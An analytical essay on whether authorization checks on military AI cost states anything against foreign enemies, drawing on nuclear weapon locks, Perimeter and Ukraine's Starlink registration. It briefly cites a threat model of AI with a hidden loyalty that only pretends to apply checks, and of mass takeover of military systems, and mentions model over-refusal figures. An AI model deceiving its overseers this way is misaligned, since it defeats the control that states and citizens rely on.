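# Whether authorization checks on state AI cost anything against foreign adversaries

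## Limits on who commands state AI and limits on what it may do to an enemy

Governments are putting artificial intelligence into weapons, intelligence work and policing, where it must be able to distinguish real orders from false ones. An authorization check verifies that an order comes from people entitled to give it and that they followed the required procedure. The check may be a password, a digital signature on the message, or a rule that two officers must both approve. Nuclear weapons have had codes for this purpose since the 1960s. People who want such checks on state AI mostly worry that a general, a president or an intruder could turn an automated force on the country's own institutions. Whether the checks also weaken the state against foreign enemies is a separate question.

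The question became practical in the United States in 2026. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon wants this four-star headquarters to bring together its scattered drone efforts by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is still a proposal, but the Army already has instructions to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

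### One order, three tests

Suppose one AI system controls a unit of forty armed drones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes software of this sort, which combines the feeds from many sensors, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. The unit receives a message with instructions to destroy the vehicles at a certain crossroads within the hour.

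When an officer orders drones to a crossroads, an authorization check verifies who sent the order. It lets the order through if the signature belongs to the officer who commands that sector, and keeps the drones on the ground if it belongs to a colonel who seized the headquarters that morning. The check uses only the message and a list of who may order what, so its result doesn't depend on what is at the crossroads.

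Now suppose the head of state sends the order, having followed every procedure, and the vehicles belong to protesters in the capital. The order passes the authorization check, but a domestic-use limit blocks it. Such a limit forbids using a system on the state's own population, whoever gives the order.

In another case, the sender is entitled to order the strike and the vehicles are foreign, but they are ambulances. Or the rules may require a person to look at each target before a drone fires, and nobody has looked. In both cases a conduct limit stops the strike. This is a rule on what a system may do to a foreign enemy, again regardless of who gives the order.

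A ban on repression restricts whom the state may target. It applies no matter who commands the system, and it doesn't limit what the state may do to a foreign army. It is therefore separate from both limits on who may direct the system and limits on what the state may do to its enemies. Designers who treat it as an authorization check may believe that they have dealt with repression once only the president can command the drones, even though the president could still order it.

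A domestic-use limit is also harder to build than a signature check, which is only arithmetic. The limit requires determining whether, for example, a man with a rifle in a border town is a citizen, an invader, or a citizen fighting for the invader. That takes sensors, records and guesswork, and a wrong guess can shield an enemy.

A legality check, in which a system or a person assesses whether an order is lawful before carrying it out, spans all three kinds of limit, because the law has rules about who commands, the use of force at home and the conduct of war. A designer who builds one into a drone may have imposed all three, perhaps without meaning to.

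American policy has parts of both kinds of limit. In his June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to update its standing directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days so that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is at least the outline of an authorization check. The memorandum also bars the national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech, which mostly protects people at home. The existing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), limits conduct by calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, mentions that standard alongside the new memorandum. No updated directive had become public by 4 December 2026,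 three months after the deadline.

These limits are less distinct than they look. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the proper succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Those last words may only describe what a chain of command is for. They may instead mean that an order with an unlawful objective falls outside the chain, in which case a system built to respect the chain would have to judge the objective as well as the sender. "Respect the chain of command" could also mean "do what the person at the top wants", which gives no protection against that person.

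### The claim that checks cost nothing

Human soldiers can refuse orders, which is a rough check on whoever commands them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that replacing soldiers with machines would remove this check. Anyone who wants to seize power today has to win over soldiers, and people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has restrained leaders throughout history. Automating part of an army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. Repression would also become easier, with fewer police and officials who could resign or talk to the press, and a rogue commander with a thousand drones would no longer depend on a thousand subordinates. The report's argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.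 It says that military systems of that time simply followed instructions, and that their human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

There is a reasonable argument that authorization checks don't weaken a state against foreign enemies. A check tests who sent an order and by what route. It contains no rule about which foreign targets to hit, with what weapon, or how hard. Any order against a foreign enemy therefore passes if entitled people give it by the proper route, and it also passes a limit on domestic use because the target is foreign. This means the state's government can order anything against a foreign enemy that a rival government could order from systems that obey whoever controls them. The checks and the domestic limit block only orders from impostors, mutineers and thieves, and orders that send the state's forces against its own people. No government needs any of these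 to win a war, and blocking forged orders gives the state an advantage over the rival if its enemies are good at forging them.

Most of this argument is true by definition. Its weak point is that a machine has to verify that an order is valid, in time, while somebody is trying to prevent it. The argument covers which orders the rules allow, but wars also depend on how quickly and reliably those orders arrive. Nor does the argument apply to limits on what AI may do to an enemy. A state that forbids its drones to fire until a person has approved each target is at some disadvantage against an enemy with no such rule, however good its reasons.

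History gives some reason to suspect that authorization checks on state AI could weaken a country against foreign adversaries. Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from their own officers, which political scientists call coup-proofing, and this seems to have made their armies less effective. Pilster and Böhmelt's *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) argues that coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units, so that a country fights worse the more it coup-proofs relative to its opponent. Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* finds that coup-proofing states appear substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after allowing for regime type and material strength.

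This carries over to a signature check on a drone less than the bare correlation suggests. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* lists the older methods as duplicate institutions, severe limits on communication between branches, and promotion for loyalty over merit. Each of these directly makes an army worse at its job. A digital signature does not change who gets promoted or whether branches can communicate. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) points out that many of the skills that make an army good at conventional war also make it more dangerous to its own regime. Human officers who have those skills can use them against the regime. An authorization check might separate the skill from the danger by leaving the machine as capable as before and restricting only who can activate it. But a scheme that divides drones among commanders who cannot easily coordinate would bring back one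 of the old defects, and the old results would then apply to it.

Narang and Talmadge also report that states whose militaries have a significant internal role appear to win wars less often, which favors the advocates. This is a correlation among human armies, and countries may use soldiers at home because they are already in trouble. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that keeping the army out of domestic affairs weakens it abroad.

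### What a check can cost, and what it can save

The ways in which a check can hurt a state against a foreign enemy are fairly easy to list.

1. It takes time. Somebody has to approve, and a link has to carry the approval. The Pentagon itself worries about a slower version of the problem. In a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported. The memo concerns approvals to buy and field equipment and leaves the rules for using it in combat alone, but the trade is the same.
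2. It makes mistakes. A false refusal occurs when a system blocks or delays an order that was lawful and properly authorized. With signatures the usual culprits would be dull ones, such as an expired key or a list of officers that nobody updated after a transfer. When an AI model judges the content of a request, the errors are of another sort. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test that puts questions about military rules to language models, found few outright refusals; the highest rate listed was 1.7%, or nine questions. They tended to cluster, though, in high-consequence matters such as when the rules authorize an engagement. These were models answering questions, with no weapon attached, so the figure says little about how often a drone would refuse.
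3. The people who approve may be dead, or out of reach. An attack that kills or cuts off everyone who can give a valid order is called decapitation, and it works better the fewer such people there are.
4. The check is one more thing for an enemy to attack. Jamming the approval link can be enough to ground the force, with no need to shoot anything down. In the June memorandum Trump required that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Any check that can stop a weapon has to live with that requirement.
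5. Somebody has to pay for it, maintain it and train people to use it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives an idea of how this can go. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Of ten officials on AI projects whom the auditors surveyed, three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use.
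6. A rival may believe that the state will hesitate. If an enemy thinks that three officials must agree before the drones fly, it may gamble on finishing before they do. This can do damage even if the check would have worked perfectly, because the rival acts on the belief. It is an inference from how deterrence works, and evidence either way would be hard to come by.

Authorization checks also block orders that a state wants blocked. A false acceptance occurs when a system obeys someone who was not entitled to give the order, and a fully obedient system makes this error every time an intruder gets hold of the controls. Forethought's report warns that an attacker with much better cyber tools than anyone else could take over many military systems at once, especially if they share software and therefore its flaws. If a check relies on keys stored elsewhere, the attacker must steal the keys as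 well as break in. The check does not help if the attacker can rewrite the code that performs it.

Enemy soldiers who capture a drone can make little use of it if each mission needs a new approval, but they can use a fully obedient drone against the side that lost it.

Traitors are harder to stop because an officer who turns still has a valid signature, so his orders will pass a check that requires only one. Stopping him takes a quorum, a rule that a set number of officials from a named group must approve, such as two of five. But a quorum makes delay and decapitation worse. Forethought also discusses AI with a secret loyalty, built to serve someone else while appearing to serve the state. A check on incoming orders may do nothing in that case, since the system might only pretend to apply it.

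### Adding it up

These costs and gains belong in one sum. Over a year, the net cost of a check for one military task is roughly

$$C = V(r + d)L + U - A\,s\,H$$

$V$ is the number of valid orders. The check wrongly blocks a share $r$ of them and approves a share $d$ too late, and each such failure loses $L$. $U$ is upkeep. $A$ is the number of invalid orders a year that a fully obedient system would carry out, $s$ is the share of them that the check stops, and $H$ is the harm that each would do. The share of false acceptances is $1 - s$. If $C$ is zero or below, the no-cost claim holds for that task.

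Making the same test stricter usually raises both $s$ and $r$, and loosening it lowers both. Improving one without worsening the other requires a better test.

The two tasks below use the same ten-second check. In one, staff plan a strike over several hours, and in the other, a battery has perhaps fifteen seconds to shoot down an incoming drone. All the numbers are invented, and one unit of loss is the loss from delaying a planned strike by an hour.

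| Invented figures, per year | Planned strike | Drone defense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid orders ($V$) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly blocked ($r$) | 1% | 1% |
| Too late to matter ($d$) | 0.5% | 20% |
| Loss per failure ($L$) | 1 | 10 |
| Upkeep ($U$) | 30 | 30 |
| Invalid orders ($A$) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share stopped ($s$) | 90% | 90% |
| Harm per invalid order ($H$) | 500 | 500 |
| Net cost ($C$) | 0 | 2,085 |

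For the planned strike, the state loses 15 units to fifteen failures and 30 to upkeep, while the check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 500 = 45, so the state breaks even. A staff that finds its order blocked can telephone, fix the key and send the order again. The battery crew cannot, so each failure lets a drone through, and there are 210 failures instead of fifteen. The state loses 2,100 units to these failures, while the check still saves only 45. For the check to break even there, invalid orders would have to arrive almost five times a year instead of once in ten years.

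The planned strike example is also weak because nobody knows $A$, the yearly rate of invalid orders. The check causes a net loss of 22.5 units a year if invalid orders come once in twenty years, but a net gain of 45 if they come once in five. People who disagree about whether checks have a downside may disagree about how often someone will try to seize control of the army.

The faster kind of task is likely to become more common. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

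The large figure for drone defense comes from when the check happens, which a state can change. Under pre-launch authorization, an officer could approve the battery each morning to fire on one type of target in one area of sky for that day, with no further approval needed. Five or six of the 365 approvals a year would fail, and each failure would leave the battery idle for an hour. With a thousand attacks a year, an idle hour adds about 1.1 units of loss on average, so the failures would add about 6 in all. The check would protect less, because someone who took over the battery at noon could use it until the next morning. If it stopped 60% of invalid orders instead of 90%, it would prevent 30 units of loss, which would offset its upkeep. The net loss would fall from 2,085 units to about 6.

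The calculation's one serious defect is that it uses averages. A 1% rate of false refusal could mean that the check refuses one order in a hundred at random. It could equally mean that the check works perfectly for ninety-nine days and blocks every order on the hundredth, because the enemy has killed the officers who approve orders or jammed the link to them. The enemy will attack on that day if it can, and $L$ will then be far higher than on any other day.

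## Codes and two-person rules on nuclear weapons

Since the 1950s, nuclear planners have wanted weapons that can be fired even if the enemy has killed the president, but that a thief, an ally or a rebellious colonel cannot use. To prevent unauthorized use, the United States relies on two kinds of code. According to War on the Rocks, an authentication code proves that the person giving an order is legally entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks a missile or a warhead.

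### From the order to the weapon

The lock on an American nuclear warhead, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a particular code. The government keeps the designs secret, but in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) pieced together a likely version from open publications.

A nuclear bomb needs high voltage to set off its detonators. In Bellovin's reconstruction, the code lock is a set of switches on that electrical path, which stay open and keep the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. A tamper-resistant skin encloses the switches so that a thief can't bypass them with a wire. A unit ordered to use the weapon therefore also needs the code. Air bases hold the codes in encrypted form, and Bellovin suggests that the launch message could carry the key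 that decrypts them.

Early electromechanical locks on nuclear weapons used four-digit codes, so a thief who tried one of the 10,000 combinations every eight seconds would find the right one in less than a day. Recent locks use six or twelve digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Some weapons probably also destroy their own internal parts, without causing a nuclear explosion, if an intruder tries to bypass the lock.

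The missile that carries the warhead has separate controls. For the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the United States has kept in silos since 1962, two officers sit in an underground launch control center. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. If both agree that the order is genuine, they enter the unlock code that came with it and turn their launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control center has to do the same.

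The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Neither the codes nor the two-person rules test the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, once asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The codes only check authorization and don't limit conduct or check whether an order is legal.

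Even the president needs a credential, which he carries on a small card. Bellovin reports that Jimmy Carter's codes were once sent to the cleaners, and that the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after a gunman shot him. Either mishap could have led to a legitimate order being refused if a war had started while the codes were missing.

### Allies, madmen and front lines

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had already stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. They feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one.

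Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. stop a single psychotic individual from using a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during high tension or combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

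He thought existing measures already dealt with the lone madman, at least partly. Protection against seizure would remain incomplete until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

In a separate note, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) argues that the locks were a defense against physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. This goes too far, since Wiesner's third purpose explicitly covers American forces. Bellovin is more persuasive when he argues that Kennedy could hardly have asked Congress for money to protect the country from its own generals, whereas Congress was already uneasy about weapons in allied hands.

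There were also reasons to worry about generals. Bellovin's slides quote a senior officer who used to fear that his superior, Thomas Power, was unstable. Power headed Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the officer believed Power could have launched the force under certain conditions. According to Bellovin, the French government set off one of its own bombs during the war in Algeria, officially as a test, to keep it away from rebellious generals.

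American generals disliked the locks but accepted them because they had a military use. The army wanted nuclear shells and mines close to the West German border, where a Soviet armored attack could overrun them in the first days of a war. Soviet troops who captured a locked weapon couldn't fire it, and neither could a lieutenant about to lose his position. The army could therefore place these weapons further forward than would otherwise have been prudent, so the authorization check added to what the state could do against a foreign enemy.

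The same mechanism worked on a larger scale when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but couldn't operate it, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term "always/never dilemma" for the problem of ensuring that nuclear weapons always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear command, thought that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible on the "always" side. In a passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that they expected commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any hour of any day.

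In the cost formula's terms, "always" requires no false refusals or late approvals, and "never" requires no false acceptances. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that every nuclear state has to trade one against the other. Extra layers of approval slow the response and leave the arsenal more exposed to a first strike, while removing them makes an unwanted launch more likely.

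The American services gave priority to weapons always working when ordered. For years the Air Force and the Navy blocked coded switches on weapons that only they held, arguing that in an emergency the code might never arrive from the White House, according to an article in Common Dreams (2014). An Air Force general added that a saboteur who understood the lock could "dud" the whole Minuteman force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that strict discipline was the best safeguard. Pakistan later suspected that American lock technology might contain a hidden kill switch.

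Wiesner had already addressed some of this. He wrote that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from higher headquarters, but he regarded this as a problem of communication and management. Any force under central control must already receive an order to fire, and the number can travel by the same route. If necessary, leaders could also release the numbers to the American custodians in the field, which would restore readiness to its 1962 level.

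The argument about the route is strong because a code adds very little delay to an order that must come from above anyway. Releasing the codes is a less satisfactory answer, because leaders would be most tempted to do it in a crisis, and Wiesner's third purpose was to prevent unauthorized use in a crisis.

### A slow installation

Wiesner estimated that the full NATO program would cost $23.4 million and finish by August 1964. The government gave it the highest national priority in March 1963 (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). It still took far longer than Wiesner expected. Bellovin notes that some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks in 1974, and the military needed about two more years to equip the last of its short-range weapons. As late as 1981, about half the locks were mechanical combination locks.

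Kennedy's order did not cover long-range missiles based in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that officials put off a decision about those until they had a feasibility report.

Missile submarines were the last to get launch controls, which Bellovin's slides date to 1997 at the latest. Slow radio is probably part of the reason. Ordinary signals hardly penetrate seawater, and Bellovin gives a rate of one bit per minute for the very low frequencies that reach a submerged boat. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes. A submarine can receive faster signals near the surface, but an enemy can find it more easily there. These limits gave the Navy more reason to fear a missing code. It also had less to gain from a lock, because a submarine at sea is out of reach of a mob or an unreliable ally.

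The Navy relied on its officers instead. The captain and the executive officer must agree that an order is valid, and by some accounts the weapons officer must as well. Today they also need keys from safes that nobody aboard can open until the launch order arrives with the combination. The submarine has to receive that order in any case.

### The code of eight zeros

The best evidence that operators thought a lock would hinder them comes from the Minuteman force. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command quietly set the unlock code to eight zeros. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that nobody had dialed in any other digit. By Blair's account, the command was less afraid of an unauthorized launch than of a safeguard that might interfere with a wartime order. Robert McNamara,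 the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair that he had personally seen to the locks' installation. When he learned that everyone knew the combination, he said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

In a 2014 document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, quotes more of the document, in which the Air Force explained that a crew must first unlock the missile, two control centers must then command the launch, and these steps need codes that the control centers do not store.

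Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. In the June 1973 edition, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978, the checklist included a step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code.

Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, explains the difference. The command removed the enable code from the control centers and installed new panels that could unlock a missile only with a code from the launch order. The Air Force's explanation to Congress fits the system after that change.

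The zeros were probably not just a placeholder that crews would have replaced in a war, because the checklist has no step for replacing them. The Air Force's denial might still be true in a narrow sense, if it means only that no crew ever unlocked a missile for a wartime launch.

The documents therefore support Blair's main claim that, until 1977, a Minuteman crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a code from higher command. His account of the command's motive depends much more on his word. He also wrote that the code stayed at zeros during the height of the Cold War's nuclear crises, which can't be right for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 if the lock did not yet exist. Ten months after that crisis, the Pentagon was still postponing its decision on Minuteman locks.

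Bellovin adds the correction that a permissive action link is part of the warhead, whereas the panel with the zeros controlled the missile. Someone who removed a warhead from its missile would have bypassed the panel. One officer who knew the code still could not have started a war alone, since he would have needed his partner and a second control center.

Strategic Air Command finally activated the lock to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews and put each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. The new code was meant to stop the other officer, left alone at the controls, from launching by himself. Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. In 2004 he had linked the change to his own warnings about terrorists, but the official history supports the sleeping arrangement as the reason.

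The same command first bypassed the code because it might be a hindrance in war, and later used it as a substitute for an officer who was awake. The years before 1977 are no evidence that a working code leaves readiness intact, since the crews didn't depend on one. They are better evidence that supervision can fail, because a defense secretary believed for decades that a safeguard was in force when the people operating it had made it meaningless.

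### If the people with the codes are dead

One remedy for decapitation is predelegation, which gives lower commanders authority in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower did this in the 1950s for emergencies when there might be no time to reach him. But a commander who is to fire after the capital is destroyed needs more than permission. He must also have the code, or a weapon without a lock, and he will have it on ordinary days too unless someone hands it over at the last moment.

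Arceneaux classifies nuclear states by when they hand over the practical ability to fire.

| Arrangement | When commanders become able to fire | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accidents, and commanders who fire without permission |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Preparations that alarm the enemy, and weaker political control amid confusion |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | A first strike that prevents retaliation |

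Arceneaux puts China in the assertive group and Russia in the conditional one. In peacetime, Russia stores its warheads apart from its ballistic missiles, and a launch order requires the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. Russian weapons have locks, but Arceneaux expects Russia to remove them during mobilization. Russia could then launch faster, but it would lose the locks' protection against unauthorized use just when its officers were under the greatest pressure. A commander whose position was about to fall might fire without authorization to avoid losing his weapons.

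The Soviet Union also developed a system called Perimeter, often called Dead Hand by Western writers, which entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described it as a series of conditions. A high official had to switch it on during a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then had to show signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they did, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and no further signs of attack came, it shut down after perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, because someone able to order retaliation was presumably alive. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets to broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles.

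Accounts differ on whether Perimeter can launch missiles without human action. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically once activated. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in 1993 that the Soviet military had rejected the automatic design. Later researchers, including Pavel Podvig, hold that a person still has to act before anything launches. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational.

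Perimeter makes a decapitation strike much less attractive to an enemy, but it also weakens the usual check on who gave an order. Once it is on, a few duty officers can start a nuclear war without hearing from any political leader. A single explosion and a communications failure could be enough to leave the decision to them.

Yarynich thought the system made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, and he would feel less pressure to launch on a false alarm because he was confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is plausible if the leader trusts the system, but it does not address the danger that the officers in the bunker or the sensors might be wrong.

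### The cost in readiness

Wiesner, Blair and Bellovin report no case in which a lock or a missing code made an American nuclear weapon unavailable when it should have been ready. This is only modest evidence that the checks were harmless, because the services keep such failures secret and Blair was looking for weak safeguards rather than for missiles that wouldn't fire. Blair does cite a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, including mechanical failures, security lapses and broken safety rules, but his summary doesn't list locks that failed to open separately.

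The locks have never been tested in war either, since the only nuclear attacks took place in 1945, before any weapon had one. Drills can show whether a crew enters a code correctly, but not whether the code would arrive after an enemy had destroyed half of the communications system. The military objection of the 1960s was about that situation, so sixty years of peacetime operation have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

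Wiesner put the cost of the locks at $23.4 million, or about $250 million today, which is a small sum for control over every American nuclear weapon in Europe. Relying on people costs more than relying on locks, and the American code let Strategic Air Command manage with fewer crews. Bellovin says that Soviet officials declined an American offer of lock technology in 1971 because they preferred to have people watch other people. They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer, an arrangement that resembles the duplicate institutions of older coup-proofing.

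The difficulty of keeping control can also affect how a state fights. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that unauthorized launches become more likely after a first limited nuclear strike, because war requires a flexibility that tight control rules out. The contributor therefore recommends that the United States rely less on limited nuclear options. If that is right, a state that insists on firm control gives up some ways of fighting, even though no code blocks them. The argument is untested, because nobody has fought such a war.

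Most of the differences between nuclear weapons and military AI make the nuclear record too favorable a guide to how authorization checks would work on AI. Nuclear weapons are few enough that governments can afford to give each one special hardware and trained custodians. Orders to use them are so rare that a crew may never receive one. A drone force may need thousands of orders a day, many of them from junior officers close to the fighting, so even a small rate of false refusal would show up quickly. Checks on drones also usually have a smaller benefit, because an unauthorized drone strike does far less harm than an unauthorized nuclear launch unless the drones are part of a coup. A single nuclear launch could kill millions of people, which justifies almost any precaution.

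A nuclear lock also performs a very simple check, comparing one string of digits with another. The nuclear record is therefore useful for assessing a signature check on a drone, but it can't be used to estimate how often an AI system that had to judge the order itself would refuse a valid one.

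## Registered satellite terminals and jammed drones in Ukraine

Drone warfare in Ukraine involves far more orders than nuclear weapons do, and the enemy tries every day to block them. Since February 2026, Ukraine has kept a list of the satellite terminals that may go online over its territory, which is an authorization check on equipment. Its drone crews also usually pick each target over a live video link, so a human approves the strike for as long as the link holds. The terminal list put Ukraine at little disadvantage. Live approval can be a large disadvantage or almost none, depending on how late in the flight it has to happen.

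### A list of permitted terminals

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, works through a small portable dish. Ukrainian troops use it to share video from reconnaissance drones and to correct artillery fire. A dish mounted on a drone lets them fly it far beyond the range of ordinary radio. Until 2026 Starlink was close to a fully obedient system, because it served almost anyone who had a terminal and a working account. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Russian forces had been using it since at least 2024. Middlemen imported the terminals and opened accounts in the names of front people in third countries.

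Russia stepped up its air attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026, mostly after its developers had begun fitting Starlink terminals to drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. These drones fly low and resist jamming, and operators can steer them in real time. Since late 2025, the Russian drone unit Rubikon had regularly posted videos of them striking targets 50 to 250 kilometers behind the front. On 27 January, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

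By 31 January, Ukraine had put in place a crude first countermeasure that blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour. Anything moving that fast was probably an attack drone, but Ukraine couldn't tell from its speed whose drone it was.

A list of approved terminals can. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains how an owner gets a terminal onto it:

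1. The owner finds the terminal's identifiers, which are a kit number on the box and a second number in the app.
2. A military communications officer enters them in DELTA, the army's battle management system. Companies apply through a state web portal. Civilians go to a service center with an identity document, and anyone with several terminals has to bring them all.
3. The ministry passes the approved terminals to SpaceX, which then serves only those over Ukraine.

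The scheme checked who owned each terminal and also required listed civilian terminals to stay still or move slowly.

Ukraine checks each terminal once, in advance. A drone crew with a listed terminal needs no new approval for each mission, so the check adds no delay in combat. However, the check covers only the terminal and not the person using it, so a Russian soldier who captures a listed terminal can use it until somebody removes it from the list. *Russian army faces comms crisis amid Starlink cut and Kremlin crackdown* (Spencer and Goedemans, 2026) reported that by March 2026, Ukrainian authorities were warning that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals for them. Better cryptography would not expose such an applicant, because she is a real Ukrainian with genuine papers.

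Ukraine has kept its list of registered satellite terminals. On 30 November 2026, the broadcaster 24 Канал reported that owners could now register with an additional type of serial number.

### What Russian units lost

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising Ukraine's defense minister, said on 5 February that the enemy had "a catastrophe" and that all Russian troop control had collapsed, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Less involved observers reported milder effects. Colonel Ants Kiviselg, head of Estonian military intelligence, said the cut-off had disrupted Russian command, fire orders and coordination between units, but he would not say that the chain of command had collapsed, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Feb. 13-16, 2026* records no panic withdrawals and no significant loss of Russian command and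 control, although reactions may have slowed.

Sources agree more about drones. The Institute for the Study of War reported on 14 February that the shut-off was disrupting Rubikon's short- and mid-range strikes, and on 26 February that Russian drone operations were still disrupted across the front. The Russians therefore had no adequate replacement after three weeks. One Russian unit on the Zaporizhzhia front reportedly killed twelve soldiers on its own side after a terminal failed.

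The ground fighting changed less than some figures suggest. The Insider counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week, but 1 February was unusual, since the Russians averaged about 180 attacks a day across January and February. Ukraine also retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week by one calculation, and 49 by a more conservative one. Spencer and Goedemans note a dispute over how much of that land Russia had held.

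The Kremlin slowed Telegram, a messaging app that Russian troops relied on, within days of the Starlink cut-off, which made the effect of the cut-off even harder to isolate. The Institute's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* describes local Ukrainian counterattacks that probably took advantage of both disruptions, but how much the Starlink cut-off contributed is unknown.

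Still, this is an unusually good case for an authorization check. Nobody knows how many invalid orders a check against coups will have to stop, but the Russians were using thousands of terminals daily. Every day without the list of registered terminals therefore brought more false acceptances, and stopping even some of them was very valuable.

### Ukrainian terminals that went dark

The list also shut out some of the Ukrainian troops it was meant to protect. Beskrestnov said that troops had problems if they had not promptly submitted their private terminals for registration. This matters because many soldiers use equipment that they or a charity bought. Beskrestnov did not say how many troops were affected or name any units. OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research center, relayed his view that the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems, and added that the vast majority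 of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

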